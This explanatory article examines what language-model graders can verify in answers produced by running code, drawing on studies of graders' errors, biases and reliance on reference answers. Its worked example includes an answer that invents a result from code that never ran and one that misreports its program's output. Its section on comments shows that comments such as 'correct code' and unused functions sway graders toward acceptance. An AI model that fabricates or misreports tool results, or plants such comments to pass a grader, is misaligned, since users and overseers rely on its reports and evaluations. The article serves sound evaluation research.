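# Grading AI answers that rely on executed code: what a language-model grader can and cannot verify

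## What does a grader see when an answer was produced by running code?

A grader, also called an LLM judge, is a language model that scores or compares the answers of other models. Companies and researchers use graders to rank models on benchmarks, select training data and supply the reward in reinforcement learning. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) describes automated evaluation, often with a language model doing the grading, as increasingly central to how organisations measure and compare AI.

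Many of the answers that graders now score come from models that use tools. For example, a model that gets a question about a spreadsheet can write a short program, run it and report the result. A tool-assisted answer is one whose content depends on code the model ran, or claims to have run, or on files it read or produced. These answers are awkward to grade because the grader may see only the last step of the work.

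### How graders work

Before language models could grade answers, developers could use people or deterministic checkers. People can judge almost anything, but they are slow and expensive and often disagree. A deterministic checker is a program that tests an answer or a final state by fixed rules. It costs very little and always returns the same verdict, but somebody has to write the rules in advance. A checker that looks for the string "25%" will fail an answer that reads "a quarter". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (an engineering article from January 2026) lists this brittleness among the weaknesses of code-based grading, though it also uses "grader" for programs and human reviewers. Language models can handle paraphrase, and *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives two further reasons for using them: they reduce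 the need for human labour, and they return an explanation with the score.

In pointwise grading, the grader scores one answer alone. In pairwise grading, it reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, though some developers also allow a tie. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, write pointwise grading as a function that maps a question *x* and an answer *y* to a number *s*(*x*, *y*), and pairwise grading as the choice of whichever answer has the higher *s*. Zheng and colleagues point out that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Ten models make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Pointwise grading avoids these extra comparisons, but its scores may miss small differences and may shift when a developer changes the grader model. When answers are calculated,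 both numbers in a pair can be wrong, in which case the answer the grader picks is wrong too.

The instructions to a grader can be very short. One sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) supplies only the question and the response, and asks for a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Developers who want more control write a rubric, a structured set of explicit criteria. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes rubric grading as a series of yes-or-no verdicts, one per criterion, instead of a single overall impression. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) lists verifiability as one property of a good rubric, meaning that the criteria allow independent and reproducible evaluation. Whether a criterion is verifiable depends partly on the evidence the grader receives. For example,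 "Counts the orders from every region" is a clear criterion, but a grader that receives only a percentage cannot apply it.

A reference answer is an answer that the developer accepts as correct and gives to the grader for comparison. Reference-free grading doesn't use one. With a reference, the grader checks whether an answer matches instead of working out whether it is right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends using a reference for factual tasks where the grader may lack reliable knowledge. However, a reference requires someone to have already solved the problem, which is usually not the case for questions people ask about their own files.

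Graders make two kinds of errors: false acceptances, which pass wrong answers, and false rejections, which fail correct ones. A grader can also abstain, meaning it reports that the evidence does not settle whether the answer is correct, but only if its instructions allow it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, publishes evaluation software called Inspect. According to UK AISI's *Model Grading*, Inspect's default instructions ask for a grade of C (correct) or I (incorrect), so a developer who wants abstentions has to write different instructions.

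### How a model runs code and reports the result

A code interpreter is a tool that runs the programs a model writes, normally in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files. The developer makes the tool available, but the model decides whether to use it. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Code execution tool*, Claude usually runs code for data analysis, file parsing and long or precise calculations, and answers simple arithmetic directly.

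When Claude uses the tool, it writes a command. Anthropic's servers run the command and send back what the program printed, any error messages, and a return code, which is 0 if the program finished without an error. Claude reads this and may write more code. The tool described in OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* supports the same loop, and if a program crashes, the model can keep rewriting and rerunning it until it works. At the end, the model writes up the result in prose.

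The model writes the commands and the prose. The system, not the model, writes the execution record, which is a log of the code that ran and what it returned. The program's output is in the model's context when it writes "25%" in the prose, but the model generates those characters the same way as any others, and no mechanism copies the number from the output or checks it afterwards. Nothing stops the model from describing a calculation that never took place.

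Developers can lose the record by accident. The interface in OpenAI's *Responses* has a convenience property, `output_text`, that collects the text of a response and omits everything else. The printed output of Python code is included in a response only if the developer requests it by name. A developer who passes `output_text` to a grader leaves out both the program and its results.

### Five levels of evidence

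*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines the standard grader as a function of two inputs, the thing being evaluated and its context. It treats these inputs, together called the packet here, as all the evidence the grader has. Code results and file contents are among its examples of decisive evidence that a packet may lack. For a tool-assisted answer, the packet can contain any of five levels of evidence, each including the levels before it.

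1. Final text only. The grader reads the question and the prose answer. This is the default in Inspect, where the grader gets the original prompt, the final answer and a grading criterion, and the developer must switch on the rest of the conversation. A sample prompt in OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide to a feature that OpenAI is retiring, is thinner still: it contains a reference answer and the output text, without the question.

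2. Text and code. The grader also reads the program, as the model presents it. It can now compare the method with the question. It has no proof that the program ran.

3. Text, code and execution record. The system's log joins the model's account. OpenAI's *Trace grading* describes grading of this kind, in which the grader works from a full log of an agent's decisions, tool calls and reasoning steps. Half-records exist too. A log of the model's tool calls without their results is enough to establish that the model submitted some code, and leaves open what the code printed.

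4. All of that plus the attachments, which are files that came with the question or that the model delivered as part of its answer. Anthropic illustrates the gap between words and state with a flight-booking agent: the agent may announce that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A spreadsheet that a model was supposed to correct is in the same position. Somebody has to save such files in time, since OpenAI discards a sandbox's data after 20 minutes without use, and Anthropic returns only the files that Claude leaves in a designated output directory.

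5. The ability to run code. A tool-using grader can run code or other tools before it gives its verdict. Xu and colleagues describe the process as a cycle: the grader reasons, writes a program, reads what the program returns, and repeats until it is ready to decide. The system of Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, first asks whether a tool would help with the answers at hand, runs the useful ones on each answer, and then makes its choice with the results in view.

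These levels describe what a careful reader could establish from the evidence. An actual grader may do worse, particularly with code, because predicting a program's output by reading it is unreliable.

### One workbook, five answers

Suppose a shop keeps its orders in a workbook with one sheet per region. Each row is an order, and a column named `refunded` holds 1 if the shop refunded it and 0 if not. The South sheet comes first, with 300 orders and 90 refunds. The North sheet has 100 orders and 10 refunds. A user uploads the workbook and asks for the overall refund rate. There are 100 refunds in 400 orders, so the right answer is 25%.

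Five models each reply with one sentence giving a percentage, and each presents a short program as its working.

Answer A is correct. Its program loads every sheet, stacks the rows and takes the average of the column:

```python
sheets = pd.read_excel("orders.xlsx", sheet_name=None)
orders = pd.concat(sheets)
print(orders["refunded"].mean())
```

It prints 0.25, and the model reports 25%.

Answer B loads both sheets but calculates a separate rate for each region, 30% and 10%, and reports their average, 20%. This is wrong because it gives North's 100 orders the same weight as South's 300.

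Answer C uses the same program as A. The program prints 0.25 and the model writes 35%.

Answer D displays A's program too, but the model never ran it. It made up a figure of 28%.

Answer E leaves out one argument:

```python
orders = pd.read_excel("orders.xlsx")
print(orders["refunded"].mean())
```

The program runs without an error and prints 0.3, and the model reports 30%. But according to the documentation for pandas, the Python library both programs use, `read_excel` loads only the first sheet unless the programmer asks for more, so the program never read the North sheet.

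These figures are hard to tell apart because most of them are weighted averages of the same two regional rates. If *w* is the weight on South, the combined rate is *w* × 30% + (1 − *w*) × 10%. The correct weight is South's share of the orders, 3/4, which gives 25%. Answer B in effect sets *w* to 1/2, and answer E sets it to 1. The invented 28% in answer D corresponds to a weight of 0.9, which is wrong here but could be right for a shop with a different mix of orders. Only the 35% in answer C is impossible, because no weighted average of 30% and 10% can exceed 30%, and a grader needs the regional rates to notice that.

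| Answer | Reported rate | Fault | Evidence that first exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | None | None needed |
| B | 20% | Averages the regional rates | Text and code |
| C | 35% | Prose contradicts the program's output | Execution record |
| D | 28% | No code ran | Execution record |
| E | 30% | Reads only the first sheet | Attachments |

A grader that sees only the text has five confident sentences and no reason to prefer one. With a reference answer of 25%, it would fail B, C, D and E, but it would also pass an invented figure that happened to be 25%. Without a reference, the grader has to judge by plausibility, which can count against the correct answer too. For example, a grader that knew the two regional rates but made B's mistake would expect 20% and wrongly reject A.

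A grader that sees the code can catch the error in B, because it can read the step that averages two rates. The code doesn't help with C or D, because the program in each is correct. For E, it gives a hint at most. A grader that knows the pandas default can work out that the program loads only one sheet, but many workbooks have only one, and the program doesn't show that this workbook has two.

With the execution record, a grader can detect the problems in C and D. The log for C contains 0.25 where the prose has 35%, and the log for D contains no run. (If D had come with no program, a grader at the text-and-code level might have suspected a problem, but models often leave working out of an answer, so the omission would be weak evidence.) The record does not expose the error in E, where the return code is 0 and the printed 0.3 matches the 30% in the prose. Even if the program had also printed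 the number of rows, 300, the grader would need to know that there should have been 400.

Opening the workbook exposes E, because the North sheet is there and the program ignored it.

Running code helps the grader confirm A, but the grader can find all of these faults without it. Looking at the second sheet is enough to reject E's method, whereas confirming 25% means counting refunds across 400 rows. Readers are bad at such counts, but a three-line program gets them exactly right. To run that program, the grader needs the workbook as well as an interpreter.

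### Four questions about a computed answer

Each of the four wrong answers goes wrong at a different point between the workbook and the sentence. A grader therefore faces four separate questions:

1. Did the code run? In D it did not.
2. Did the model report the output faithfully? In C it did not.
3. Does the code compute what the user asked for? In B it computes an average of rates.
4. Were the inputs right? In E a quarter of the orders were missing.

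A yes to one of these questions is not evidence of a yes to the others. B's program ran, and the model reported its output accurately. C's model ran the right program on the right data and then wrote down the wrong number. A grader that passes an answer because the log shows a run and the printed number matches the prose has checked only the first two questions. Comparing the answer with a reference answer doesn't directly settle any of the four, because it checks the number and not how the model got it.

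The third and fourth questions are separate because they require different evidence. A grader can check the method by comparing the program with the user's question, but it can check the inputs only against the file. E could fairly be called a coding error, since the line that loads the workbook is part of the program, but the same program would be correct for a workbook with one sheet.

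## Can a grader check a calculation by reading it?

A grader without an interpreter can still try to redo a calculation by writing out the steps and comparing its result with the one in the answer. It generates these steps one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. It will usually write the correct next line, but nothing guarantees this, whereas a processor adds two numbers correctly every time.

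If a developer pastes all 400 rows of the shop's workbook into the grader's prompt, the grader has to go down the `refunded` column and keep a running count to confirm a refund rate of 25%. At each step it can skip a row, count a row twice or write the wrong total, and a wrong total carries over into every later line. A model can use a formula to find in two lines that the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 sum to 500,500, but no formula gives the number of refunds in a column of orders.

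### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and the model never corrects a mistake. The chance that it gets all *n* steps right is then *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.999, this chance is about 37% for 1,000 steps and about 67% for the 400 rows of the workbook.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the formula for the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to *s*, which is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*). At *p* = 0.999, a model has an even chance of finishing about 693 steps without a mistake, and at *p* = 0.9999, about 6,931. A small gain in accuracy per step therefore makes much longer tasks feasible. But to count the workbook correctly 99% of the time, a grader could make no more than about one mistake in 40,000 steps.

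Real models don't satisfy these assumptions. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total without writing out any working. Almost all the models got the first step right nearly every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had been a constant 99% per step, 86% of its runs would have had no mistakes by then.

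Part of the reason is that one error makes the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues edited the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, and accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, did not. Reasoning models could also carry out far more steps in one go. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it had to answer directly, while its reasoning counterpart R1 managed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100.

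Dependence between steps can also make the formula's estimate too low. Suppose a model makes no slips on half of its problems and slips on 0.2% of steps in the other half. Its average accuracy per step is still 99.9%, but over 1,000 steps it succeeds 57% of the time instead of 37%, because many of its slips occur in problems where it has already slipped.

Self-correction helps more. If a model notices and repairs nine out of ten slips, its effective error rate drops from 0.1% to 0.01% per step, and its chance of getting through 1,000 steps without an uncorrected error rises from 37% to 90%. But a model that misread a row the first time may misread it again and fail to notice the slip. *LEAD* (2026) still describes accuracy as falling rapidly over long sequences of simple steps, and argues that larger models are more accurate at each step but their errors still compound.

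### Predicting what a program prints

When the grader has the program as well as the answer, it can try to work out what the program would print. CRUXEval, a benchmark from 2024, measures this skill with 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. The model must predict the output from the input or the input from the output. According to *Codoku* (2026), GLM 5.2 solved all 1,600 tasks when working as an agent that could run code, so the benchmark is no longer informative for models with tools.

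*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (October 2026) is a harder test and closer to what a grader would face. It uses 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly solutions to programming contests. Each case pairs one program with two inputs, one of which makes it run longer. In one case, the inputs are strings of 5 and 1,002 characters. The models, which could not run code, had to predict the final output for both inputs. For the longer run, they also had to give the exact values of chosen variables partway through a loop and just after it.

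| Model and reasoning setting | Output, shorter run | Output, longer run | Values inside loop | Values after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |

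So language models can trace some code. With enough reasoning, the best of them got 93% of the shorter runs exactly right, and newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra may do better. Accuracy falls on the longer runs, but length may not explain the whole drop, because the longer inputs also change the values and the branches the program takes. The models failed on nearly all the questions about 30 inputs to a routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 6 of 120, and the other models answered none.

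The reasoning setting matters at least as much as the choice of model. Developers often want graders to be fast and cheap, and a grader that must give its verdict immediately works under the conditions in the second and fourth rows of the table.

If a grader predicts the output of longer runs as well as GPT-5.6 Sol did, and rejects any answer that differs from its prediction, it will wrongly reject 23% of correct answers. It will seldom accept a wrong answer, because it would have to predict the same wrong number. A grader with an interpreter could run the code instead of predicting its output.

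### Judging whether code is correct

Graders often face a different question, whether a program does what the user asked. A grader can answer no after finding a single fault, which may not take much tracing. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) gives the example of a faulty function for the greatest common divisor. Claude Haiku traced the call for 35 and 21 to a call for 14 and 21, saw that the next call would repeat the same two numbers, and concluded after those two steps that the function would never finish.

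Earlier graders were poor at finding such faults. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* that GPT-4-turbo, the best of the eight models they tested, judged 50% of wrong implementations to be correct. In later work, graders more often make the opposite error. Jin and Chen (2026) found in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* that graders rejected a large share of correct programs, and even more when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. By Farrag's averages of their results, false rejections rose from 41.9% to 60.7%.

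Farrag repeated the experiment in November 2026 with six current models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. The models read short Python and Java functions but could not run them. Among programs whose labels Farrag had checked against stronger tests, the models wrongly rejected 10.6% of the correct ones when they gave only a verdict, and 16.0% when they also had to give an explanation and a fix. They wrongly accepted about 1% of faulty programs under either prompt. Claude Opus 5.5, which Farrag tested separately, rejected 3.8% of the correct programs under the longer prompt.

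Some rejections counted as errors were right, because further checks showed that 79 of the programs labeled correct failed on valid inputs. Many of the Java programs among them failed on very large numbers or on remainders of negative numbers, which the tests had not covered. In one round of checks, Farrag confirmed 39 new defects, and models had already named 29 of them when rejecting the programs. With corrected labels, the false rejection rate fell to 3.7% for verdicts alone and 5.9% for verdicts with an explanation and a fix. These rates may be slightly too low, since Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a model had rejected.

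Graders can be this good at judging programs and still get many outputs wrong because they can spot an error in a program without working out its output. Claude Haiku saw that the function would loop forever without computing any greatest common divisor. A reader can likewise reject answer B from the line that averages two rates, without knowing either rate.

However, the 1% figure is not a reliable estimate for tool-assisted answers in general. Farrag's programs are short and self-contained, each comes with a written requirement, and most of the faulty ones are correct programs with a defect added deliberately. An answer to a loose question about a messy spreadsheet differs in all these respects. Results also vary with the kind of code. Farrag cites RTLReview-Bench, a 2026 benchmark of hardware designs, on which twelve current models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs.

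### Comments and names that change the verdict

A program's behaviour doesn't depend on its comments or on what its variables are called. A grader's verdict can. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, collected 200 beginner contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each. They removed the comments and then made six kinds of change, none of which affects what the program does:

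- a comment that an expert wrote the code
- a comment that a beginner wrote it
- the comment "correct code"
- comments that describe a different task
- random strings of letters in place of the variable names
- an extra function that the program never uses

All the graders tested were susceptible. Adding the words "correct code" to incorrect Python programs raised GPT-4o's false acceptance rate from 36.9% to 49.0%. Comments describing the wrong task raised GPT-4o's false rejection rate for correct Java programs from 13.5% to 40.2%. Random variable names and large amounts of unused code usually made graders more lenient. Adding eight unused functions to incorrect Python programs raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's false acceptance rate from 36.5% to 53%.

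Moon and colleagues also told the grader to come up with test cases before scoring. This reduced the average effect of the changes, especially on incorrect programs, but overall accuracy fell from 71.6% to 66.75%.

The graders in this study date from 2023 to early 2025, so these effect sizes are out of date. The risk still matters for tool-assisted answers because the model being evaluated writes the comments. Suppose answer E had the comment "load every regional sheet" above the line that loads only the first one. The comment would describe what the user wanted, so a grader that trusted it would have no reason to look up what `read_excel` does. A developer can use an ordinary program to strip comments before grading, but this also removes accurate, useful ones.

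### Correct verdicts with wrong reasons

Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Solver to System*, tested newer models on harder code and examined the reasons behind their verdicts. They collected 32 Python programs that simulate physical systems such as heat, waves and fluids. They made a faulty copy of each, for example by flipping a sign or adding a term that doesn't belong in the equation. The faulty copies run without an error, but the physics is wrong. Each original and each faulty copy came in four versions, for 256 programs in all: with its original comments, with no comments, with comments from an unrelated simulation, and with meaningless names.

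Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash, each at two reasoning settings, first judged whether each program was physically valid by reading it. They could then take up to six actions, such as running a modified version or analysing its saved output, before giving a final verdict. At its higher reasoning setting, Gemini 3.7 was right 93% of the time from reading alone. Running code added 1.9 percentage points, compared with 9.3 for Gemini 2.5 without reasoning. Even after running code, that model recognised only 25% of the valid programs as valid when the comments came from an unrelated simulation. Misleading comments and meaningless names had little effect on Gemini 3.7, which suggests that the biases Moon and colleagues found are not permanent features of language models.

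A second grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then assessed the models' justifications, but only in the 488 cases where a model had correctly called a faulty program invalid. For each case it received the valid program, the faulty program, a person's note on the expected symptom and the model's justification. It did not receive any output from the runs, so Berman and colleagues told it to list unverifiable runtime figures separately instead of counting them as errors.

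Gemini 2.5 often reached the correct verdict for a wrong reason. With reasoning on, 21% of its justifications contained a false claim about the code and 31% missed every real defect. In one case, with reasoning off, it correctly reported that a simulation produced invalid values but attributed them to the calculation of a shock wave's speed, which was correct. The fault was a reversed sign elsewhere. Gemini 3.7 identified at least one real defect every time, and made false claims in 3.2% of cases at its high setting and 4.9% at its low one.

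These figures depend on the second grader, so Berman and colleagues had a human expert mark 20 of the justifications, five from each model setting, without seeing the grader's marks. The expert and the grader agreed in 18 cases on whether the justification found none, some or all of the defects, and in 19 on whether it found any. They also agreed in 18 on whether it made a false claim. In the other two, the grader had flagged a claim by Gemini 2.5 that the expert accepted, so the 21% may be somewhat too high. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for agreement in 18 of 20 cases runs from 70% to 97%. The second grader also had an easier job than the models it was marking, because it could compare the faulty program with a valid one line by line. Its agreement with the expert is therefore weak evidence of how well a grader assesses reasons without such a reference.

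A separate experiment in the same paper is closer to grading a program and its output together. Eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, received a simulation's code, its equations, a description in words and a table of its numerical results. The task was to determine whether all four described the same system. The models reported a disagreement 47% of the time when there was none, and only somewhat more often, 63% of the time, when the code was faulty. In 21% of the cases with faulty code, they wrongly identified the table of results as the part that didn't fit.

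### Checks that do not need the number

One response is to tell the grader not to trace the code. Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, trained a small model to write Python functions that it could later use as tools. They tested whether a function gave correct answers by running it on 16 questions the model had not seen. A grader scored quality separately. In its prompt, they told it not to "mentally execute the code", on the grounds that this is unreliable, and to make structural checks instead.

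The grader first looks for visible warning signs, such as unfinished branches, silently ignored errors, and limits that hold only for certain inputs, and then compares the program with the task. In the prompt's example, a tidy, well-documented function that solves quadratic equations scores 1 out of 5 for correctness on a task that includes a fifth-degree equation. An ugly function that uses a suitable algebra library scores 3. The overall score can't exceed the correctness score by more than one point, which limits how much good presentation can help.

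A complete ban on tracing suits this grader, a periodically updated copy of the small model in training. It would be too strict for a strong reasoning model checking a loop that runs five times. Tam and colleagues also advise against giving the grader any structural rule that a deterministic checker can enforce exactly, such as requiring a function's name to match the name in its description.

For the refund question, a grader can check several things by reading:

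- **The method.** Answer B averages two regional rates, and the user asked for the rate over all orders.
- **Missing cases.** Some cells in the `refunded` column might be blank. The pandas `mean` function skips blank cells, so if a blank means "no refund", the rate will be too high.
- **The unit.** The average of a column of zeros and ones is a fraction between 0 and 1. If the program prints 0.25 and the answer says "0.25%", the answer is a hundred times too small.
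- **Whether the number is possible.** Each order is 0.25% of 400 orders, so the rate can be 28% or 28.25%, but it can't be 28.1%.

The last check requires the number of orders, and some of the others need outside facts too. A grader that doesn't look these up tends to be too lenient. In *Beyond Output Correctness*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 1,069 cases in which automatic evaluators misjudged a model's reasoning about code. In 709 of them, the evaluator gave a high score to incorrect reasoning. A common cause was accepting a plausible claim without checking it against the documentation or the rest of the code. "`read_excel` loads the workbook" is a claim of this kind.

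Answers A and D use the same program, and both pass all four checks because 25% and 28% are possible rates for 400 orders. The grader cannot determine which is right by reading the code.

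## How well can a grader mark a question it cannot answer itself?

A grader without a reference answer can make its own by solving the question first. If it makes the same mistake as answer B on the refund question, it will accept B and reject A.

Graders do work this way. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, examined the reasoning that graders wrote while marking problems without a reference, and found that they tended to produce a solution of their own for comparison. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false rejections contained a mistake in the grader's own solution. (Another language model looked for these mistakes, so the figure is approximate.)

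### Agreement on solved and failed questions

The most direct test used BFF-Bench, a 2025 benchmark of 160 business and finance questions in 80 two-question conversations. Experts wrote a reference answer to every question. The test also used questions from the older MT-Bench, with corrections to its reference answers, many of which were wrong. Human experts marked 1,200 answers from language models as correct or incorrect.

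Five models graded answers with no reference answer, with one the grader wrote, and with one a human wrote. The graders also answered the questions, so the researchers could separate the questions each grader solved from those it failed.

The team measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance. If two markers agree on a share *p*ₒ of the answers, and would agree on a share *p*ₑ by chance, then κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ). κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For example, if two markers agree on 90% of answers and would agree on 80% by chance, κ is 0.5.

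| Grader | Solved, no reference | Solved, own reference | Solved, human reference | Failed, no reference | Failed, own reference | Failed, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
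| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, all five graders agreed less with the experts on questions the graders themselves had failed. Phi-4 did slightly worse than chance. Writing a reference first helped the graders on questions they could solve, but on the others it gave them a wrong answer to compare with. On those questions, four of the five had a lower κ than with no reference, although most of the drops are within the margin of error.

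Human-written references removed most of the gap. With them, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, reached 0.63 on the questions it had failed, while GPT-4o reached only 0.16 with its own references. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4o, because each grader failed a different set of questions and GPT-4o's set was probably harder. On the questions each had solved, GPT-4o scored higher, 0.86 to 0.78.

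A reference may help partly because it lets the grader apply the experts' own standard. The experts' guidelines told them to mark every answer against the reference, even if they found an error in it. But the reference's correctness matters too. The advantage of human-written references shrank when the team used references that GPT-4o had written and people had confirmed as correct. A developer can therefore have a model draft the references and pay people only to check them.

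Graders also marked their own wrong answers as correct more often than they did other models', particularly when they had no reference answer or had written the reference themselves. A model that averages regional rates when it solves the refund question is likely to average them again when it grades.

Matching an answer to a correct reference is usually easy when the answer is a single number. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a GPT-5 grader given the correct answers to mathematics questions agreed with rule-based marking on 99.31% of the runs that the rules could mark. References help less when many different answers are acceptable. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a grader that checked summaries for unsupported claims scored 0.552 with a reference summary and 0.565 with neither the reference nor the original article.

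### How an average hides the failure

Developers often report one agreement figure for a whole benchmark. Suppose a grader can solve 80% of the questions, and agrees with experts on 95% of the answers to those questions and 55% of the answers to the rest. Its overall agreement is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 55% = 76% + 11% = 87%.

The grader's overall agreement is 87%, but on a fifth of the benchmark it is only about 55%, close to the 50% that tossing a coin would give if half the answers are correct. That fifth accounts for 9 of the 13 percentage points of disagreement. It also contains many of the questions a developer most needs marked well, because nearly every model gets the easy ones right.

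Splitting the figure requires a sample of questions with trusted answers. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) proposes using such a sample to calibrate a grader before it marks without references. The first stage tests the grader's knowledge of the task it will mark. In the second, the grader marks answers with and without a reference, and with the reference at different places in the prompt.

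Kranti and Vajjala compared grading with and without a reference answer in three languages. Without a reference, the graders tended to give credit to wrong answers. Adding one reversed as many as 85% of the correct-or-incorrect verdicts in some settings. Because a grader could be copying a bad reference, Kranti and Vajjala checked a subset against human annotations and found that the reversed verdicts generally agreed with them.

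Other experiments also found graders too generous. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 graders on responses to 5,000 prompts. Their ratings clustered near the top of the scale because most responses look good when a grader sees them alone. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, tested 14 models on checking feedback for 366 faulty Python programs. Most nearly always approved the feedback, whether or not it was right. A high rank on a public chat-model leaderboard did not predict that a model would catch errors.

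These results are compatible with the false rejections that Zhou and colleagues found. A grader that can't solve a question may reject a correct answer because it differs from the grader's own attempt, or accept a wrong answer that sounds reasonable if it only reads the answer through.

### Hard questions and convincing answers

In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had eight open-weight models answer questions with definite answers from three mathematics datasets and then grade pairs of answers. For each pair, the grader had to decide whether both answers were correct, only the first was, only the second was, or neither was.

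The best grader overall, Llama 3.1 70B, chose correctly for 90% of pairs on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, 74% on the multiple-choice questions in AQUA-RAT, and 61% on the competition problems in MATH. The four best graders recognised more than 95% of the pairs in which both answers were correct. They did worst when both were wrong, which is common on hard questions.

Stephan and colleagues then looked at pairs of answers in which exactly one was correct. When the correct answer came from the model that did better on the dataset overall, graders usually picked it, in some cases almost every time. When it came from the weaker model, in many cases they picked it less than 20% of the time.

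The low figure probably reflects both a bias towards better writing, as Stephan and colleagues suggest, and the grader's inability to solve the question. A question that the stronger model fails and the weaker one gets right is unusual, and the grader may well fail it too. If the question is multiple-choice, the weaker model may have guessed the answer.

To test whether graders respond to style, Stephan and colleagues trained simple statistical classifiers to predict a grader's verdicts. One used word frequencies in the two answers. Another used only short sequences of parts of speech, such as a noun followed by a verb, which contain no numbers and almost none of the reasoning. The classifiers correctly predicted about 70 to 75% of the verdicts.

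How striking this result is depends on how much the verdicts vary. If a grader calls both answers correct 60% of the time, a program that always predicts "both correct" will be right 60% of the time without reading the answers. Style can also be a clue to correctness, since answers with confused reasoning are often written unclearly. The result suggests that graders use surface features, but it doesn't show that 70% of their verdicts ignore the mathematics.

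Stephan and colleagues also asked whether a model is more useful as a grader or as another solver. Letting a grader choose between two models' answers improved accuracy by less than one percentage point on average over using the better model alone. Having the grader answer the question too, and taking the majority of the three answers, worked at least as well on average. The same graders were good at telling which model was better over a whole dataset, which is easier because errors on single questions can cancel out.

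Zhou and colleagues separated the difficulty of the question from the ability of the model that answered it. Fifteen models, from small open-weight ones to GPT-4o, answered each of 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning 64 times. The researchers measured each problem's difficulty by the average success rate on it. The same models then graded samples of the answers.

Graders accepted more of the correct answers as the problems got easier, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers they rejected. The rejection rate depended much more on which model had written the answer. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made other visible errors, while strong models were more likely to miss a case early and then reason consistently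 from that mistake. Answer B is a small example of this second kind of error.

### Is checking easier than solving?

One objection is that a grader doesn't need to be able to solve a problem, because recognising a solution is easier than finding one. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) makes this argument for chains of reasoning, where a model checking a solution only has to confirm that each step is valid, rather than discover a sequence of deductions that leads from the premises to the conclusion.

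Some answers are much easier to check than to find. A standard example in computer science is the Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Finding one can take an enormous search, but anyone can check a proposed route by following it. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) uses this task to show that a model can learn to verify answers without learning to generate them. It proves that one kind of reward model can become a reliable verifier while its chance of producing a correct answer rises by no more than a constant factor, so a chance that starts tiny can stay tiny.

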